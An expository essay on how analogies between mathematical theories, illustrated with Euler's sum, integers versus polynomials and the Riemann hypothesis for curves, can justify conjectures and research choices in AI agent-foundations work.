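# Judging agent foundations research that is justified by analogy

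## What it means to justify research by an analogy between theories

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend. Its most theoretical branch, agent foundations, seeks mathematical theories of agents, meaning anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, and of how ideal or limited agents reason, learn and choose. Much of this research starts from a theorem in a mature subject such as probability theory or mathematical logic. The theorem holds under assumptions that no real machine meets, such as unlimited computing time. Researchers then conjecture that a similar theorem holds in a neighboring theory with more realistic assumptions, and some spend years looking for it. Their main reason is often an analogy between the two theories.

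The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty. When both are formal theories, the source is the one in which somebody has already proved a result, and the target is the one in which people hope for a similar result. A dictionary is an explicit list pairing objects, operations and theorems of the source with their counterparts in the target.

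### Integers and polynomials

The polynomials in this example have a variable t, as in t² + 3t + 4, and their coefficients come from the numbers 0 to 6, with arithmetic that wraps around at 7. For example, 5 + 6 is 4, because 11 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7. These seven numbers form a finite field, a finite set where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) according to the usual rules. Any finite field would work, and q stands for the number of its elements. *Analogies between Z and Fq[t]* (Pollack, 2013) gives a dictionary between the whole numbers and these polynomials that includes the following entries.

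| Integers | Polynomials over a field with q elements |
|---|---|
| positive integer | monic polynomial (leading coefficient 1) |
| prime number | irreducible polynomial (not a product of two polynomials of lower degree) |
| absolute value | q raised to the power of the degree |
| 1 and −1 | the nonzero constants |

Counting remainders explains the entry for size. Division by the integer 5 can leave five different remainders. Division by a polynomial of degree 2 leaves a remainder of the form at + b. There are seven choices each for a and b, which gives 7², or 49, possible remainders.

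The dictionary is powerful because division with remainder works for both the integers and the polynomials, and much of elementary number theory can be proved with little else. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3 with remainder 2, which is smaller than 5. Likewise, t² + 1 = (t + 1)(t + 6) + 2, and the remainder 2 has lower degree than t + 1. Division with remainder can be used to prove, for example, that a prime p which divides a product ab must divide a or b. If p does not divide a, repeated division with remainder yields integers x and y such that px + ay = 1. Multiplying by b gives pbx + aby = b. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides b. It quickly follows that every integer above 1 factors into primes in only one way. Every line of this argument still holds when "prime" is replaced by "irreducible polynomial" and "smaller" by "lower degree".

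Other results become false when translated word for word. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles and Taylor proved in 1995, rules out nonzero integers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The same statement is false for polynomials over the seven-element field, because t⁷ + 1⁷ = (t + 1)⁷. The middle coefficients in the expansion of (t + 1)⁷ are all multiples of 7, which equal zero in this field. Pollack gives a true version that excludes exponents divisible by 7, common factors and solutions made up only of constants.

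It also has a short proof, which takes derivatives of the polynomials. That proof can't be copied directly to the integers because, as D'Alessandro (2023) points out in *Unrealistic Models in Mathematics*, the derivative of an integer is always 0. Taking derivatives is therefore a critical step, meaning a step of the source proof that has no obvious counterpart in the target. Adapting the proof would require a repair, which is a new construction in the target that serves the same purpose. The polynomials are now the source, because the source is whichever theory already has the theorem.

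### Three jobs for an analogy

People use analogies like this one to come up with conjectures, to argue that a conjecture is likely to be right, and to decide what to work on. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, makes nearly the same distinction between generating, accepting and pursuing a hypothesis. The three uses need different evidence, and it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing.

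Suggesting a conjecture is the least risky use of an analogy, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to refute. Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity relates whether one odd prime is a square modulo another to whether the second is a square modulo the first. Replacing primes with irreducible polynomials, and absolute values with the sizes of the polynomials, gives a candidate law for polynomials. This is the most naive guess available, and Dedekind showed in 1857 that it is correct, with a proof modeled closely on one of Gauss's. The same procedure also produced the false version of Fermat's theorem.

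An analogy can also make a conjecture more plausible without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of plausibility. In the first, plausibility is a degree of belief, and each relevant similarity raises it a little. In the second, a conjecture is plausible if it passes an initial screening that sets it apart from the mass of things that might be true. According to the encyclopedia, individual analogies in mathematics are almost always meant to establish plausibility in the second sense. An analogy that succeeds repeatedly can do more, and D'Alessandro lists higher confidence in existing hypotheses among the things number theorists get from polynomials. One example is the abc conjecture, whose polynomial counterpart is a theorem. The conjecture is roughly that when a + b = c and the three numbers share no factor, c is seldom much larger than the product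 of the distinct primes dividing them.

Researchers also have to decide whether to spend years on an idea. Philosophers call an idea pursuit-worthy if it deserves research effort, whether or not it is probably true. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) treats pursuit-worthiness as a trade-off between an idea's benefits and its drawbacks. A conjecture with a one in twenty chance of being true may deserve a year of work if a proof would matter a great deal and an easy test could refute it in the first month. A conjecture that everyone believes may not be worth any work if no method for proving it is in sight and nobody would use the result.

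Nyrup (2014) argues in *Analogy & Pursuitworthiness* that an analogy can justify pursuing a hypothesis, whether or not it also justifies accepting it. It can do this by letting scientists apply a set of well-understood modeling tools to a new area. In *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, Nyrup examines how physicists modeled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, and finds that neither an argument from plausibility nor the hope of unifying two fields explains why the model was worth developing. *Exposition and guidance by analogy* says that an analogy is usually not good enough to use for engineering, but is often good enough to help decide what to investigate.

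Number theory has a similar long-running pursuit, that of a field with one element. Standard algebra rules out such a field because a field must contain a 0 and a 1 that differ. D'Alessandro describes how mathematicians have nonetheless developed many theories of it since Jacques Tits suggested the idea in 1957, partly because it would fill a gap in the dictionary and might help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Whether this work was a sensible use of their time is a separate question from whether the object exists.

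A bad analogy does the most damage when researchers use it to decide what to pursue. For years some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as if they were tuning forks, and searched the lines of atomic spectra for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. That program ended, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns of analogies that become entrenched, so that researchers go on constructing data to fit them.

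### Who does agent foundations, and on what

The field is small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, published that December, listed Abram Demski, Alex Altair and Sam Eisenstat among the people in agent foundations proper. It gave separate entries to several close relatives:

- Work on "tiling" agents, which studies how a system could modify itself and keep its goals, had between one and ten full-time workers.
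- Natural abstractions, the attempt by John Wentworth, David Lorell and others to explain how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts translate into another's, also had between one and ten.
- The learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues, which includes a generalization of Bayesian learning called infra-Bayesianism, had three.

For comparison, the reviewers estimated that more than 500 people work on adjusting the behavior of existing models through training. All these figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

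Two conferences give a fair picture of the field in 2026. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) opened applications for a five-day meeting of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The topics were decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) and bounded optimality (the best an agent can do with limited resources). Iliad, which organized that meeting, also announced a broader 2026 conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, for more than 100 people. Its topics included singular learning theory, a statistical theory that some researchers use to study how neural networks change during training. Arb classifies that work as interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, but its advocates face the same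 problem of applying theorems outside the settings in which they were proved.

### Three finished theories

Most of this research borrows from three older bodies of theory.

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the agent carries it. The definition leaves out the work of listing the outcomes and doing the sums.

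A Bayesian prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to rival hypotheses before seeing the evidence. To update, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to a coin being fair and 0.1 to it being two-headed. After three heads in a row, the products are 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to about 47%. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so an agent that leaves out the true hypothesis can't learn it by updating.

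A formal proof system consists of a precise language, a set of starting statements (axioms) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can also express claims about what they can prove, by coding statements as numbers. This property matters for agents that reason about themselves.

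Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward using a prior over all computable environments. No computer could run it exactly. Dellago has announced AIXI Labs, a safety organization that works on AIXI.

### Why the field leans on analogy

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025), who works in the field, explains why it has so few experiments. The research concerns powerful agents that do not exist yet. Building one to test a theory would be too dangerous, and Altair thinks current AI models do not show the phenomenon the theory describes. The methods are therefore almost entirely mathematical. A commenter on the post objected that humans and present-day models are both agents to some degree, and that a theory that explains nothing about either deserves little trust when applied to stronger systems.

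The commenter has a point, since an idealization ought to hold approximately somewhere. But the experiment is often hard to set up. Testing a theorem about a reasoner with unlimited computing time on a machine with limited time first requires a theory of how the two relate, and frequently nobody has one.

Expected utility, Bayesian updating and formal proof already give clean accounts of parts of what an ideal agent does. It is often easy to identify which of their assumptions fails for a real machine, such as that the agent has time to consider everything or that the true hypothesis is among those it considers. A natural next step is to weaken that assumption and try to repair the theorem. Even if this succeeds completely, the result is still a theorem about idealized agents, and applying it to an actual AI system requires an argument or experiment that connects the two.

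Defenders of the field also draw much looser comparisons. Altair likens it to Alan Turing's work on computability and to the physics behind the first nuclear reactions, and someone else might claim that a new theory will do for AI what calculus did for rockets. These comparisons are between episodes in the history of science, and people dispute how much they show. They come with no dictionary, so nobody can name the fact about agents that corresponds to a given lemma about rockets. This means there is no critical step to look for and no point at which the transfer visibly fails.

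When an analogy is between two formal theories, anyone who knows the mathematics can write out which terms in one correspond to which terms in the other, follow the source proof line by line, and find where it stops working. But being able to check an analogy isn't enough reason to spend years working on it. We also need to know when such an analogy is a good reason to work on something.

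## How an analogy can make a mathematical conjecture more plausible

In 1650 the mathematician Pietro Mengoli asked for the exact sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …). Leonhard Euler found the answer in 1735 by applying a fact about polynomials to a function that isn't a polynomial. Nobody could justify the step at the time, but the answer was right. Philosophers who study analogy in mathematics often test their theories on this case, since the derivation is short and mathematicians now know exactly what was missing from it.

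### Euler's sum

A polynomial's roots are the values of x at which it equals zero. If a polynomial has constant term 1 and two roots, 2 and 3, it must be (1 − x/2)(1 − x/3). Multiplying this out gives 1 − (1/2 + 1/3)x + x²/6, so the coefficient of x is minus the sum of the reciprocals of the roots. The same rule holds for any number of roots, if you include complex roots and count each repeated root as many times as it occurs.

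The sine function has a power series, which looks like a polynomial that never ends: sin(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …. Dividing by x gives

sin(x)/x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

This has constant term 1. Sine is zero at every multiple of π, and dividing by x removes the zero at x = 0, which leaves π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. Euler treated these as the roots of a polynomial and wrote

sin(x)/x = (1 − x/π)(1 + x/π)(1 − x/2π)(1 + x/2π)…

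Multiplying the factors in pairs turns the right-hand side into (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…. Each x² term in the expanded product comes from the x² part of one bracket and the 1 from all the others, so the coefficient of x² is −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). In the power series, the coefficient of x² is −1/6. If the two expressions are the same function, these coefficients must be equal, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.6449.

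Euler could check π²/6 against a numerical estimate of the sum of 1/n². The series converges so slowly that its first thousand terms give only 1.6439, but in 1731 Euler had rewritten it with terms that shrink by more than half each time and got 1.644934, which matches π²/6 in every digit. He also tried the method on other sums. Comparing the x⁴ terms gives π⁴/90, about 1.0823, for the sum of 1/n⁴, and the first five terms of that series already add up to 1.0804. Applied to 1 − sin(x), the method gives 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which Leibniz had established in the 1670s by other means.

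Some of Euler's correspondents still objected that sine might have complex zeros that he had left out. It has none, but nobody had shown this. In 1743 Euler published another derivation of the sum that did not use the infinite product.

### Zeros do not determine a function

The argument has a bigger gap than the one about complex zeros, because a function's zeros and its value at x = 0 do not determine the function. Since eˣ is never zero, eˣ·sin(x)/x has exactly the same zeros as sin(x)/x, and it also equals 1 at x = 0, but its series begins 1 + x + x²/3. Euler's method would give it the same infinite product, and comparing the x² terms would then make a sum of positive numbers equal −π²/3. Multiplying sin(x)/x by e raised to the power cx², for any constant c, also leaves the zeros unchanged. The method then gives π²(1/6 − c) for the sum, which can be any number, depending on c.

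This can't happen with polynomials, because a polynomial multiplied by eˣ is no longer a polynomial. So the critical step is going from "same roots and same constant term" to "same function".

Karl Weierstrass showed in 1876 that any entire function (one with a power series that converges everywhere) equals a product built from its zeros, multiplied by e raised to the power g(x), where g is also an entire function. The product includes extra factors where they are needed for convergence. The zeros don't determine g, but Jacques Hadamard greatly restricted it in 1893 with a condition on growth. If a function grows no faster than roughly e raised to the power |x|ᵏ, then g is a polynomial of degree at most k.

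For sin(x)/x the growth exponent k is 1, even when x is complex, so g(x) = a + bx. The function equals 1 at x = 0, so a must be 0. It takes the same value at x and −x, so b must also be 0, which leaves Euler's product. The limit on growth excludes the alternative products with a factor of e^(cx²), and the symmetry excludes the one with a factor of eˣ. Hadamard's growth condition thus repairs Euler's derivation, 158 years after he gave it.

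### What has to match

To judge how much the analogy should have persuaded a careful reader in 1735, we can use an influential set of conditions that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Hesse put the source and the target in two columns of a table. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the two entries in a row, and vertical relations are the connections among the entries in a column.

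According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hesse had three requirements for an analogy. First, the source and target must share observable features that people could recognize before they had a theory of either, as they did with echoes and reflections of light. Second, in the source, those features must be causally connected to the feature one hopes to find in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack any essential property of the source. For example, physicists once modeled heat as a fluid, but on Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable once experiments showed that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

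Read literally, the first two conditions rule out Euler's argument, because polynomials have no observable features and cause nothing. The third condition is at least relevant, because every polynomial has a degree (its highest power of x) and an endless power series has none. But Hesse did not define "essential", and the encyclopedia's objection is that a difference can be essential only relative to a particular argument. A rectangle and a box differ in many basic ways, but some analogies between them still hold.

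The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has developed the main alternative for mathematics. He starts with the vertical relations and sets two requirements. The first is prior association, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the result one hopes to transfer. In mathematics, this connection is a proof. The second is potential for generalization, which means having reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. In practice, at least one assumption of the source proof must have a counterpart that is true in the target, and none may have a counterpart known to be false.

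Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, gives the example of a proof that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. Let the sides be x and c − x, where c is fixed. The area x(c − x) is largest where its derivative is zero, at x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The proof needs a formula for perimeter, a formula for area and the derivative test. Boxes have matching formulas for total edge length and volume, and calculus has a matching test for functions of two variables. So it is plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given total edge length, which is true.

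Bartha also considers Euler's argument plausible. The source proof is about polynomials and their roots, and sin(x)/x has a series, a constant term and a known set of zeros. A reader in 1735 who had never thought of multiplying by eˣ would have known of no assumption of the proof that failed. A reader who had thought of it would have known that the critical step fails for power series in general, and that the argument passes only if one limits it to some smaller class of functions. The analogy is the same for both readers, so an analogy can meet the second requirement just because nobody has looked hard for a failure.

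An analogy that meets Bartha's requirements gives a reason to investigate a conjecture, but very little reason to believe it. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book of the same name, Kenny Easwaran explains why with an example about used cars. Suppose a buyer knows the make and year of one car and still considers it a possible choice. A second car has the same make, and the buyer knows nothing else about it. It would be odd to rule out the second car, since for all the buyer knows it is just like the first. But the buyer should find out more before paying for it.

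### A stricter test

Cangiotti and Nappo (2022), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice*, argue that Bartha's requirements are too permissive. One of their examples is a deliberately contrived formula based on the area of a rectangle, the case n = 2 of xⁿ⁻¹yⁿ⁻¹ − sinⁿ⁻²(xy). This equals xy − 1, so for a given perimeter it is still largest for the square. The matching formula for boxes, with n = 3, is x²y²z² − sin(xyz), and by analogy it should be largest for the cube. Bartha had ruled out a similar formula because it treated x and y differently, while the proof about rectangles treats them alike. The new formula treats them alike, so it meets his requirements. Yet its conclusion is false for small boxes. A cube of volume 0.5 gives about −0.23, and a nearly flat box with the same total edge length gives almost 0.

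In another example, removing the midpoint of an interval leaves two pieces, but removing the center of a solid ball leaves only one. Hardly anyone would expect the ball to split, yet the argument by analogy that it does meets Bartha's requirements. Bartha answers that a disc is a better model for a ball than an interval is, and a disc without its center stays in one piece. Cangiotti and Nappo have a more direct explanation. A point can cut an interval in two because it has one dimension fewer than the interval, so the right counterpart for a ball is a flat slice through it, which does cut the ball in two.

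The example from algebra is harder to judge. In a group, one can multiply elements and undo the multiplication, but ab and ba may differ. If (ab)² = a²b² for all a and b, then abab = aabb, and canceling an a on the left and a b on the right gives ba = ab. The analogous conjecture, that ba = ab also follows if (ab)³ = a³b³ for all a and b, is false, since there is a group of 27 elements in which every cube is the identity and yet ab and ba can differ. Bartha counts the conjecture as plausible. Cangiotti and Nappo reply that anyone who writes out ababab = aaabbb can see that the same cancellations won't give ba = ab. They leave only baba = aabb. The counterexample doesn't refute Bartha, who never said that plausible conjectures are usually true, but it does show how little his standard for plausibility requires.

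In place of Bartha's requirements, Cangiotti and Nappo adapt all three of Hesse's conditions to mathematics:

- *Materiality*: the shared features must have some significance that people could recognize before anyone made the argument.
- *Relevance*: a robust mathematical connection must link the features in the source, and it must be a serious possibility that the same kind of connection holds in the target.
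- *No essential difference*: there must be no known difference in what is essential to the source, all things considered.

Their main case for the first condition is another problem of Euler's, which is to find a rule relating the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a convex solid. A convex polygon has as many vertices as edges, so V = E. Moving everything up one dimension suggests E = F for a solid, but this is false for a cube, which has 12 edges and 6 faces. Rewriting the polygon's rule leads to a better guess. A polygon has one face, so V = E is equivalent to V − E + F = 1. Continuing the alternating pattern suggests V − E + F − S = 1 for a solid, where S is 1 for the solid itself. This is true for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1.

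A different argument goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. We remove one face of the solid and flatten the rest, keeping all the vertices and edges. We then draw diagonals across the faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next, we remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one vertex, two edges and one face, so V − E + F still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face gives V − E + F = 2, the same rule as before.

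Cangiotti and Nappo regard the algebraic pattern as only a hint, and the flattening of a few familiar solids as real support for the general rule. Most people would agree, but the comparison is a little unfair because the flattening argument is most of a proof, so it naturally convinces more than a resemblance between two formulas.

Cangiotti and Nappo are less persuasive about triangles. The three lines from the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides meet at a point, which suggests that the four corresponding lines in a tetrahedron do too. Bartha thinks the strength of this analogy depends on which proof one starts from, and that it works if the proof uses coordinates. Cangiotti and Nappo say that coordinates weaken it, because the real support comes from a geometric intuition about centers of mass. But the coordinate proof transfers almost word for word. The point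 (A + B + C)/3 lies on all three lines in the triangle, and (A + B + C + D)/4 lies on all four in the tetrahedron. Bartha's advice to follow the source proof step by step is therefore better guidance here than intuition.

The third condition matters most when an argument goes from finite sums to infinite ones, as Euler's did. Srinivasa Ramanujan gave a notorious derivation of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. If S is the sum, then 4S = 4 + 8 + 12 + …, which can be padded with zeros to give 0 + 4 + 0 + 8 + …. Subtracting this from S term by term gives −3S = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. The right-hand side is the power series of 1/(1 + x)² at x = 1, where the function equals 1/4, so −3S = 1/4 and S = −1/12. Padding with zeros doesn't change a finite sum, and Cangiotti and Nappo say that Bartha's requirements would therefore allow it here. The derivation fails their own condition, because a negative total for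 positive whole numbers doesn't preserve an essential property of addition.

Bartha could answer that the finite argument relies on the unstated assumption that S is a number, which is false for a series that grows without limit. The value −1/12 is legitimate as the value of a related function, but not as an ordinary sum. The disagreement is largely about whether one must list such unstated assumptions before checking them.

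Cangiotti and Nappo find the step from equal roots to equal functions in Euler's argument for his sum fairly strong, because the graphs of the partial products visibly approach the graph of sin(x)/x. They find the step of comparing coefficients weaker, since power series have no degree. In light of later mathematics, the first step is the main problem, because eˣ·sin(x)/x has the same roots as sin(x)/x but is a different function. Comparing coefficients is routine once one has the product. But Cangiotti and Nappo are right that the graphs help, because the graph of eˣ·sin(x)/x is lopsided and easy to tell apart from the graph of the product. The support in this case therefore comes from the graphs rather than the rule about roots.

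Cangiotti and Nappo's conditions allow mathematicians to invent new descriptions to make an analogy work. For example, a theorem says that a symmetric matrix of real numbers is a sum of simple pieces, one for each of its eigenvalues. Some of the corresponding operators on infinite-dimensional spaces have no eigenvalues, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. Mathematicians extended it to these operators by replacing the sum with an integral over a projection-valued measure. Cangiotti and Nappo accept this as a sound analogy because such measures already made sense as an extension of ordinary measure theory, independently of the theorem.

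### Raising a probability or setting one

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya tried to write down the rules by which mathematicians informally weigh conjectures. A conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true, and a more surprising consequence adds more credibility. A conjecture also becomes somewhat more credible when an analogous conjecture turns out to be true. The strength of the analogy depends on how much hope there is of finding a common ground, a deeper fact that explains both results.

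Euler's numerical checks fit the first rule well. Suppose a skeptic gave π²/6 only a 10% chance of being correct, and thought a wrong formula would match 1.644934 by luck one time in a million. After seeing the match, the skeptic should be more than 99.99% confident in π²/6. So nearly all the confidence in the number came from arithmetic rather than the analogy. The analogy provided the formula to check, which nobody had guessed from the digits. The agreement with Leibniz's series is better evidence for the method, since it tests the same reasoning on a different function.

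The philosopher David Corfield took up Pólya's ideas in 2003 and argued that Bayesian probability could describe how analogy supports a conjecture. Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, point out that neither Pólya nor Corfield worked out the details, and they supply some. Their main example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when they wrote. Pierre Deligne had proved a counterpart of it for equations over finite fields in the 1970s. Let R be the hypothesis, W the existence of Deligne's proof, and G the claim that there is a common ground, so that the result survives the move from finite fields to ordinary numbers. They show that W raises the probability of R if four conditions hold:

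1. R is more probable given G than it is otherwise.
2. W is more probable if G is true than if G is false.
3. For someone who already knows that G is true, W does not count against R.
4. For someone who already knows that G is false, W does not count against R.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose G has probability 50%. R has probability 95% if G is true and 60% if it is false, so its overall probability is 77.5%. W has probability 90% if G is true and 50% if it is false. Learning W raises the probability of G to about 64%, which raises R to 82.5%. A mathematician who gives G zero probability should not change their mind about R. Nappo and colleagues report that a minority of experts did reject the analogy.

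The same scheme covers cases in which the new evidence is a resemblance. The series for 1/(1 − x²) is 1 + x² + x⁴ + …, and the series for 1/(1 + x²) is 1 − x² + x⁴ − …. Both converge only when x is between −1 and 1. This is easy to understand for the first function, because it blows up at 1 and −1. But the second is smooth on the whole real line, so the shared range looks like a coincidence unless something hidden connects the two. The connection is that the second function blows up at the imaginary numbers i and −i, which are also at distance 1 from zero.

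Bartha denies that analogies usually make a conjecture more plausible by raising its earlier probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons, including that an analogy often consists entirely of known facts, which leaves nothing to update on, and that the conjecture may be too new to have an earlier probability. On this view, an analogy instead gives a conjecture a starting credence high enough to make it worth investigating.

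Nappo and colleagues think that both things happen. They object that Bartha's view can't explain how Deligne's proof could support a hypothesis that most mathematicians already found plausible. But they accept that probability theory alone gives no reason to take the cube, rather than the sphere, as the counterpart of the square. Someone has to judge that one common ground deserves a non-negligible probability and the other doesn't, and they doubt that any formal rule could replace this judgment. In Euler's case, the resemblance between power series and polynomials was already known, and at most it gave π²/6 a non-negligible starting credence. The agreement with the digits then raised that credence.

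All these calculations conflict with the standard axioms of probability, under which any statement that follows logically from what one already accepts must have probability 1. The claim that the sum is π²/6 follows from the definitions, so an ideally coherent reasoner would have been certain of it all along. Nappo and colleagues review attempts to relax this requirement, find none fully satisfactory, and proceed as if the problem were solved. Logical induction is a more recent attempt to solve it.

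### Is there a general rule?

John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the search for general criteria for good analogies is a mistake. A simple rule, such as "things that are alike in some ways are alike in others", permits far too many inferences. Philosophers add conditions, find bad inferences that still meet them, and add more. Someone always ends up having to make an intuitive judgment that the rule does not cover. In the encyclopedia's example, "has the same color as" and "has the same length as" are formally identical relations, since each sorts things into separate classes. Swans of one color tend to live in groups, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that line segments of one length do too.

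In Norton's view, a particular fact that covers both the source and the target justifies an analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain peaks. The inference is good because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on the moon just as it does on Earth. On this view, one strengthens an analogy by learning more about the fact that covers both cases and setting general rules aside.

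Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule and denies ever having offered one. The requirements are guidelines, and people still have to judge which features of a proof are critical. Bartha's main objection is that Norton has the order backwards for mathematics. A theorem that covers triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts in every dimension would justify the conjecture about tetrahedra, but anyone who had that theorem would no longer need the analogy. In such cases the analogy helps people find the general fact. Bartha acknowledges that Norton applies the theory only to empirical science.

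Euler's sum supports Bartha on this point. Hadamard's theorem is the fact that covers both polynomials and sin(x)/x, but a mathematician in 1735 could not have appealed to it. Norton's theory explains very well why the derivation worked, but it would have been little help at the time in deciding whether to trust the derivation.

Despite their disagreements, none of these philosophers would judge an analogy by counting similarities. They all want some connection between the similarities and the result, whether it is a cause, a proof, a common ground or a covering fact. They also agree that a single relevant difference can outweigh many similarities, and that no mechanical procedure can decide which differences are relevant. The question this raises about Euler's derivation is whether anything besides a polynomial is determined by its zeros, and a reader could have asked it in 1735.

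## Carrying the Riemann hypothesis from curves to the integers

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to x can be from a simple estimate. Among whole numbers near n, roughly one in ln(n) is prime. Adding up 1/ln(n) for every n from 2 to a million gives about 78,627, and the actual number of primes in that range is 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

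André Weil proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov found a very different proof in 1969. The version for whole numbers stayed open until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Their proof derives from Stepanov's, so we can follow this analogy from the first conjecture to the finished theorem.

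### The same statement in two settings

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For s above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which equals the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p. The function extends to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and its other zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2.

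The zeros matter because of an exact formula. If each power of a prime p counts with weight ln(p), the total up to x is

x − (the sum of x^ρ/ρ over all these zeros ρ) + small terms.

The size of x^ρ is x raised to the real part of ρ. A zero with real part 0.9 would therefore repeatedly throw the count off by about x^0.9 as x grows, while zeros with real part 1/2 throw it off by only about √x.

For curves, the corresponding problem is to count points. Take y² = x³ + x + 1 over the field of five elements, where the numbers are 0 to 4 and arithmetic wraps around at 5. The squares are 0, 1 and 4. The right-hand side equals 1, 3, 1, 1 and 4 for x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Since 3 is not a square, x = 1 gives no points. Each of the other four values has two square roots, which gives eight points. Geometers add a point at infinity, for a total of nine.

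The Riemann hypothesis for a smooth curve over a field of q elements is that the number of points differs from q + 1 by at most 2g√q. The genus g is a whole number that measures how complicated the curve is. A line has genus 0 and the curve above has genus 1. The number of points on that curve, 9, differs from 5 + 1 by 3, which is within the bound of 2√5, or about 4.47.

This has the same form as Riemann's statement. The field of five elements is contained in larger fields with 25, 125 and, in general, 5ⁿ elements. Over the field with 5ⁿ elements, the curve has 5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ points, where α and β are the two solutions of z² + 3z + 5 = 0. For n = 1 this gives 6 + 3 = 9, and for n = 2 it gives 27. The numbers α and β correspond to the zeros of ζ. Both are complex numbers of size √5, and the general hypothesis for curves is that all such numbers have size √q. A curve of genus g has only 2g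 such numbers, while ζ has infinitely many zeros.

### A dictionary built in both directions

Richard Dedekind and Heinrich Weber started the analogy in 1882. Dedekind had developed a theory of ideals to restore unique factorization in number systems where it fails, such as the numbers a + b√−5. He and Weber extended it from numbers to algebraic functions, which until then had been studied using geometry and analysis.

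In his 1921 doctoral thesis, Emil Artin extended the analogy between integers and polynomials to finite fields. The Riemann hypothesis is trivial for polynomials alone, because their zeta function has no zeros. A short exact formula counts the irreducible monic polynomials of every degree. Over the field of seven elements, for example, there are 588 of degree 4, close to the estimate 7⁴/4, or about 600. Artin obtained zeta functions that do have zeros by adjoining square roots of polynomials, just as one adjoins √−5 to the rational numbers. He conjectured the Riemann hypothesis for these functions and checked it by hand in dozens of cases. Helmut Hasse proved it for genus 1 in the 1930s.

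Saberi (2018), in *Holography and local fields*, gives a modern account of the dictionary. Its main entries for this story are the following.

| Number fields | Function fields of curves over a finite field |
|---|---|
| rational numbers | ratios of polynomials |
| a number field, such as the numbers a + b√−5 | the functions on a curve, such as a(x) + b(x)y with y² = x³ + x + 1 |
| a prime | a point of the curve |
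| ordinary absolute value | a point at infinity |
| product formula | a function has as many zeros as poles |
| no obvious counterpart | derivatives |
| no obvious counterpart | the surface made of pairs of points |

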